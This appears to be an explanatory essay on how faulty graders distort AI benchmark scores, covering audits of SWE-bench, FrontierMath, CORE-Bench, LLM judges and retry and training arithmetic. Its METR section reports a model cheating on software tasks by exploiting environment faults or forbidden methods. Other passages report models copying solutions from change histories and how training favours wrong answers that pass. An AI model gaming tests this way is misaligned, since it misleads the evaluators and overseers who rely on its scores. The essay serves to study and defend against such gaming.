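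An agent that does nothing is a much better test of a grader, because its correct score is known. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran one on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for AI customer-service agents. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent is supposed to recognise this. The grader counted an empty response as a success on these impossible tasks. The do-nothing agent scored 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35%.

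Zhu and colleagues developed a checklist for benchmarks of this kind and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, meaning that the grader's verdict did not reliably show whether the agent had completed the task. Seven had flaws in task validity, meaning that an agent could succeed without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without completing any tasks. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs missed too many cases.

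One of their examples is the function relu(x), which returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero passes every test. The test of the heated bar with constant conductivity had the same weakness.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to help repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. This reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which security experts confirmed. Their findings describe the benchmarks in 2025, and the developers may have corrected some of them since.

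### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix a faulty grader. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Slower progress seems natural near the top of a hard test, so people could easily have concluded that the models had reached their limits.

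OpenAI then audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

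OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% the best model had reached.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter missing from the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. All the models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. A test that requires an unmentioned name therefore favors models that have seen the solution.

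An audit of failed problems is also a poor way to find false acceptances, which are most likely among the problems that models pass. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems for false acceptances. In an earlier study that Zhu and colleagues cite, Yu and others found wrong repairs that passed on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that inadequate tests made 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard wrong.

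OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

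The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, but the agents' review left only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these passes may be false acceptances. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete repairs through, as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. In other cases a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

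OpenAI has a stake in these results, since most of the flaws it found make its own models look worse than they are. But it published specific examples that others can check, and the weak tests it found are a reason to doubt high scores, including its own.

### Errors in the answer key

Experts wrote and reviewed the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a conservative estimate of the error rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The 2% figure counted only the errors people had already found, so it was a poor guide to the total number.

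Scores rose after the correction, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on the 50 hardest problems, and the article attributes most of this rise to the corrected problems. That is possible only if nearly all of the corrections helped GPT-5.5. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and passed them all afterwards, its score would have reached only about 70%. The two figures also come from different runs, so chance or different settings probably explain part of the rise.

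CORE-Bench is a cleaner case because its developers graded the same answers twice. The benchmark asks an agent to reproduce results from published papers using the papers' own code and data. In December 2025 the developers, who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with the automatic grader and 95% after they checked the failures by hand. An earlier rise from 42% to 78% came from a different scaffold (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files), not from grading.

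Part of the fault was in the tolerance. The HAL team had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next result. With three runs, the usual formula sets the limits about five standard deviations either side of the average. If the runs give 0.912, 0.915 and 0.918, the script accepts anything from 0.900 to 0.930. But if the calculation has no random element and all three runs give exactly 0.915, the standard deviation is zero and the script rejects 0.9150001. Other tasks were vague and had several valid readings. In all, the team accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth, whose data was no longer online.

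The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, so these faults affected few answers and nobody noticed them. They became important only once agents could solve the tasks in ways the developers had not expected. A grader that once worked well enough may therefore fail as models improve.

### Two judges for the same answers

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tested how much a score depends on the judge by having two judges mark the same answers. They first cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems, and set aside 247 that a judge could not mark fairly, such as proofs and problems with missing pictures. Five models answered the remaining 4,181. Omni-Judge and a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, marked the answers.

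The judges ranked the five models differently, and only GPT-5 mini put Google's Gemini 3 Pro first. They differed most on the hardest problems, where Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another 3.9 points higher.

The two judges gave GPT-5 almost the same overall score because their disagreements, on 338 answers (about 8%), went both ways and nearly cancelled. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 were due to errors in the problems or reference answers. In the other 86, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, a rate that applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed. Scaled up to all 338 disagreements, the sample implies about 280 wrong verdicts, or nearly 7% of GPT-5's answers, plus any cases in which both judges were wrong.

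Most of Omni-Judge's mistakes were failures to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one problem, the reference answer was a sum,

Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), for i from 1 to n

and GPT-5 had simplified it to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. Omni-Judge rejected this because the formulas had different structures. For n = 4 the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. Trying a few values of n does not prove that the formulas are equal, but it would have given the judge a good reason to doubt its verdict.

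GPT-5 mini, the better judge, could fail a correct answer because it was instructed to treat the reference answer as correct. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed four pairs but was incomplete. The pair 9 and 2 also works, since mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, or 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a more general, correct answer, which GPT-5 mini failed and Omni-Judge passed.

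Earlier work cited by Ballon and colleagues found that judges also have systematic biases and that small changes in their instructions can alter their verdicts. Zhu and colleagues therefore want developers to show that a judge is accurate, self-consistent, in agreement with people, and resistant to answers written to mislead it.

### How to count cheating

A result sometimes depends on the rule for what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids.

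| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. To see how the rule can have such a large effect, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two. Under those two rules, the estimate can be far above 16 hours if there are few longer tasks to show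 where success drops to half.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because the model did not do the task, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. All three also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. Under METR's usual rule, every undetected case of cheating is a false acceptance and raises the estimate.

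### Why a pass means less on hard tasks

Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The chance that a passed answer is right still depends on what share of all the answers are right, as with plausibility checks on simulation codes.

| Out of 1,000 answers | 10% are right | 1% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 95 | 9.5 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 45 | 49.5 |
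| Share of passed answers that are right | 68% | 16% |

A pass is therefore least reliable on very hard tasks, where a few passes would be the most exciting news.

If the two error rates are known, a tester can correct the score:

true share = (pass rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

In the second column, 5.9% of the answers pass, and the formula gives (0.059 − 0.05)/0.90, or 1%. But the tester has to know the false acceptance rate precisely. If it could be anywhere from 4 to 6%, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 2%, so the corrected score does not show whether the model can solve any of the tasks.

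### Selecting and training against a grader

Retrying makes the gap between a system's score and the share of tasks it has solved much larger. Suppose a system may try each of the hard tasks up to 50 times and submits the first answer that the grader passes. Each attempt has a 5.9% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is 1 − 0.941⁵⁰, or 95%. Only 16% of passing answers are still right, so the system scores 95% but has solved about 15% of the tasks. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the grader's errors depend on the task, some tasks will have no wrong answers that pass and others will have many.

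Training can do more damage because it changes which answers the model produces. In a common form of training, the model tries many tasks and developers adjust it to make passing answers more likely. As a simplified example, suppose that 10% of a model's answers are right and 1% are wrong in a way the grader always accepts. The other 89% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the grader accepts about 4% of those, so it still accepts only about 5% of all wrong answers. In each round of training, the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how often it passes.

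| Rounds of training | Answers that pass | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% |
| 45 | 97% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 6% |

At first the training works very well, because it removes the ordinary wrong answers. That leaves right answers, of which the grader fails one in 20, and wrong answers that always pass. Because these wrong answers pass more often, they slowly replace the right ones while the pass rate keeps rising. False rejections therefore matter as well as false acceptances. If the grader passed every right answer, both kinds would pass equally often and their proportions would stop changing.

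Real training is less regular than this, and developers can stop early or change the grader. It is unclear whether training of this kind explains GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR thinks that the wording of tasks and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. But the example shows why a grader's error rates, measured before training, may be far too low afterwards, when the model's wrong answers are no longer a typical sample of wrong answers.

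### Testing the grader itself

The most direct way to test a grader is to plant answers known to be wrong and count how many it passes, much as Sandia's researchers planted faults in a flow code. A tester can introduce one fault into a correct program or collect incomplete repairs from weaker models. The do-nothing agent is the simplest planted answer. The test should also include correct answers, preferably in several forms. A second correct repair with a different function name would have exposed the faulty `get_annotation` test.

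The arithmetic behind the 59 runs in reactor analysis also applies to graders. If a grader rejects all of 59 randomly chosen wrong answers, a tester can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 5% of wrong answers of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that it accepts fewer than 1% requires 299 wrong answers, all rejected. These bounds apply only to the kind of wrong answer sampled. A grader that catches simple mistakes may still miss subtle ones, or wrong answers that a model has learned to write to get past it.

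Developers should report a grader's false acceptance and false rejection rates for each type of task. Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and a tester plants one wrong answer per task. If the grader passes 1% of the wrong answers on easy tasks and 41% on hard tasks, its average false acceptance rate is 5%. That average would mislead anyone interested in the hard tasks.

Planted answers do not show how the script grades a model's real answers, so people also need to regrade a sample of those. The sample should include passes as well as failures, because regrading only failures can only raise a score. The HAL team's check of CORE-Bench had this limit, since it dealt with answers that the script had failed. The people regrading should also not know how the script graded each answer. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI required engineers to judge each task before seeing the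 automatic analysis, which they could then use as context. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they had reason to expect a fault in each. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they called a sound task broken, and how many broken tasks were among the 445 that nobody reviewed.

Human graders make mistakes too. Three engineers had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI found flaws in some of them. Mathematical proofs are especially slow to check. Scientific American reports that expert graders spent two days at Harvard marking proofs by AI models. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

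For proofs, a program can sometimes replace the human grader without this uncertainty. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Epoch AI uses it for a set of 68 mathematical problems. The check is sound only if the Lean translation of the problem is correct. An existing project had already translated 50 of the problems. Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18 and warns that these translations may contain errors.

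A grader also needs a version number, and the developers should freeze each version. Ballon and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as a combination of data set, model and judge, so that a score means little unless all three are named. After correcting a fault in the grader, the developers can compare old and new scores only if they kept the old answers and regrade them with the new version. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a hand-checked score for the top entry only. That entry leads the next by 16 points on the automatic scores. Comparing its hand-checked score with the second entry's automatic score would increase the lead to 33 points.

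A frozen grader keeps its known faults and gives developers a fixed target to train against. One remedy is to keep the final grader away from the system under test. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve published machine-learning methods. A separate agent calculates the final score by running the benchmark's standard program on test data that the agents being tested cannot access. Another agent inspects the record of each attempt for signs of gaming, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human judgement. The researchers added such protections after trial runs exposed shortcuts.

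### Whether a grader can be wrong and still rank models correctly

Few developers have the resources to do all of this, and many would say they don't need to. They want to know which model is better, and for that they think a grader that mostly agrees with human raters is enough. The argument has some merit, because a grader with the same error rates for every model gives a better model a higher score on average. With the grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, models that are right on 30% and 40% of tasks score 32% and 41%. The FrontierMath correction also seems to support the argument. According to Digital Applied, Epoch AI said the models' ranking stayed similar even though 42% of the problems had needed attention.

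The argument fails when the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose model A is right on 80% of tasks and model B on 76%. The grader passes 5% of wrong answers from both, but it fails 12% of A's right answers and only 2% of B's, because A writes its answers in an unusual form. A then scores 71% and B scores 76%, so the worse model ranks higher. Omni-Judge's errors were of this type, and correcting them changed which model came first. Coding tests that require names the task doesn't mention can have the same effect, because they favour whichever model has memorised the original repair. Leading models are often only a few points apart, so a modest difference in error rates can reverse their order.

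An automated judge can agree with people at a high rate and still miss every wrong answer. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with perfect human raters 90% of the time, but its false acceptance rate is 100%. Anyone who uses a judge to rank models should at least compare its false acceptance and false rejection rates across those models and on the hardest tasks.

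Some decisions also need more than a ranking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, requires judging whether a model has reached set thresholds. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the highest threshold for AI systems that improve themselves, but it could not base this conclusion on its own time-horizon estimates. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which also depend on graders.
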